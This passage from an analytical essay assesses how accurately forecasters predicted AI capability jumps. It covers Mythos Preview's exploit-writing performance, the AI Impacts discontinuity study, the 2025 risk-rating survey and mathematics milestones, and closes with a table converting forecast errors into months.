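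Epoch AI found strong evidence of a jump in AI's ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks, but not in its ability to find new ones. In May 2026, reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations rose to more than three times their 2025 level, but much of that rise may be due to a surge in spending on finding flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also called Mythos Preview a step up, but in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model's successor, Mythos 5, was only modestly better at these tasks.

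Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that at the launch, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release models of similar power in 6 to 18 months. That window opened in October 2026. Two months later, both OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. This suggests that OpenAI had roughly caught up, although the models were unreleased and Graham's forecast was about releases.

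### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology and published its results in 2020. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If the longest bridge span had been growing by 5 metres a year and a new bridge added 500 metres, that would be a jump of 100 years. In nearly forty trends, the researchers found ten events that were clearly jumps of more than 100 years on at least one measure, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable.

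About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. This overstates the base rate, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Many of the trends also covered centuries, so the chance of a jump in any one year was very small.

By this measure, the jump at Mythos Preview was only five or seven months of progress, far below the ten years that AI Impacts required even for its smaller category. But the measure depends on how fast the earlier trend was, so in a field moving as quickly as AI, a large gain in ability may count as only a few months. The measure breaks down when the earlier trend is flat. If the MATH record had been rising by 0.1 points a year before Minerva, the jump to 50.3% would count as more than 400 years of progress, although it was about three years when measured against what forecasters had expected.

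### Abilities without a test

People can only forecast when an ability will arrive if they have already thought of it. In 2023 OpenAI defined levels of risk for several dangerous abilities before its models had reached the higher ones. Respondents to the survey for 2025 gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's rating for cybersecurity would rise during the year, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Epoch AI thinks forecasters were right to doubt that models would invent new kinds of threat, but underestimated how much models could help people with little training. The respondents were partly forecasting OpenAI's own judgement, because the company decides when a model has reached a level. It also dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the year ended.

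Anthropic seems to have been surprised more by how strong Mythos Preview's security skills were than by what kind of skills they were. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that a month earlier Anthropic had described its best public model, Opus 4.6, as much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In one test on web browser flaws, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Almost all the successes in a later version of this test used the same two flaws, so the count makes the skill look broader than it is, but Mythos Preview was still clearly ahead when Anthropic removed those flaws.

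Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, and that the abilities followed from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects that the improvement came mainly from reinforcement learning aimed at these skills. I would give more weight to the people who trained the model, since Beren offers no evidence. But their statement is narrower than it may sound, because a model can practise much of what an attacker needs while learning to find and fix bugs.

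This dispute matters for forecasting because someone who knew Anthropic's plans could have predicted a skill that came from deliberate training, but to predict a by-product, even the developer would have needed to know how far gains in programming carry over to security. The two successes by Opus 4.6 show that the skill was not entirely absent before. Methods that count rare successes might have given some warning, though two successes are too few for a reliable curve.

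In mathematics, forecasters knew which abilities to expect next, but most got the dates wrong. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so that July. An assistant professor who commented on Steinhardt's 2022 results did better on the order of events, expecting AI to win Olympiad gold before it could replace a research mathematician. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, only 16 months after the Olympiad result. OpenAI's models had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, the month before.

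The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but it was about the share of problems with known answers that a model would solve. It gave little help in predicting whether models would solve open problems, which may require ideas that no existing test measures.

### The size of the misses

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, but one can convert each forecast error into time by calculating when the predicted scores would have reached the actual result. For the 2025 survey, the table assumes forecasters expected steady progress over the year.

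| Forecast | How far ahead | Error |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score for June 2022 | 10 months | About 3 years too slow |
| Olympiad gold in 2028, the median Steinhardt quoted in 2023 | About 5 years | About 3 years too slow |
| RE-Bench and FrontierMath in 2025 | 1 year | Within a month |
| SWE-bench Verified in 2025 | 1 year | 3 months too fast |
| OSWorld in 2025 | 1 year | 4 months too slow |
| Cybench in 2025 | 1 year | 9 months too slow |
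| Epoch index, old trend extended from April 2024 | 19 months | 19 months too slow |
| Epoch index, new trend extended from November 2025 | 1 year | 4 months too slow |

The two rows for the index were calculated afterwards, not registered as forecasts in advance. Forecasts made a year ahead were mostly off by nine months or less when scores were already rising, but they were much worse on MATH, where the record score was still near the bottom of the scale. Trends in general ability were about as reliable as the better test forecasts, except across the break in 2024. No comparable figure exists for Mythos Preview's security skills or the Riemann hypothesis, because neither the survey nor the tournament included a question about them.
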